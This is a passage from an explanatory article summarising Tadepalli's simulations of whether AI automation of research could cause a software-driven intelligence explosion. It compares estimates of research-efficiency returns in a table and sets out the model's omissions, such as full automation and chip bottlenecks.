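Both returns are above one, but the data are poor, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. In 49% of them, AI took over tasks quickly enough and efficiency grew fast enough to cause a software-driven intelligence explosion. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain numbers.

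Efficiency growth is by far the most important of those numbers. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli compares his efficiency return with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
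| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only one range is entirely above one. Several of the estimates come from chess or image recognition, where research may get harder at a different rate than it does for today's leading models.

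Tadepalli's model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. In it, people always keep some research tasks, so it can't show what happens after full automation. It also treats better judgement than the best human researchers have only as a gain in efficiency, not as a new capability.

The chips that researchers need for experiments are also left out, and including them could make an explosion less likely. A million AI researchers might produce plenty of ideas but have to wait for chips to test them. Estimates of how well extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power range from not at all to quite easily. If extra labour can't make up for it, AI progress would slow until fabs supplied more chips.
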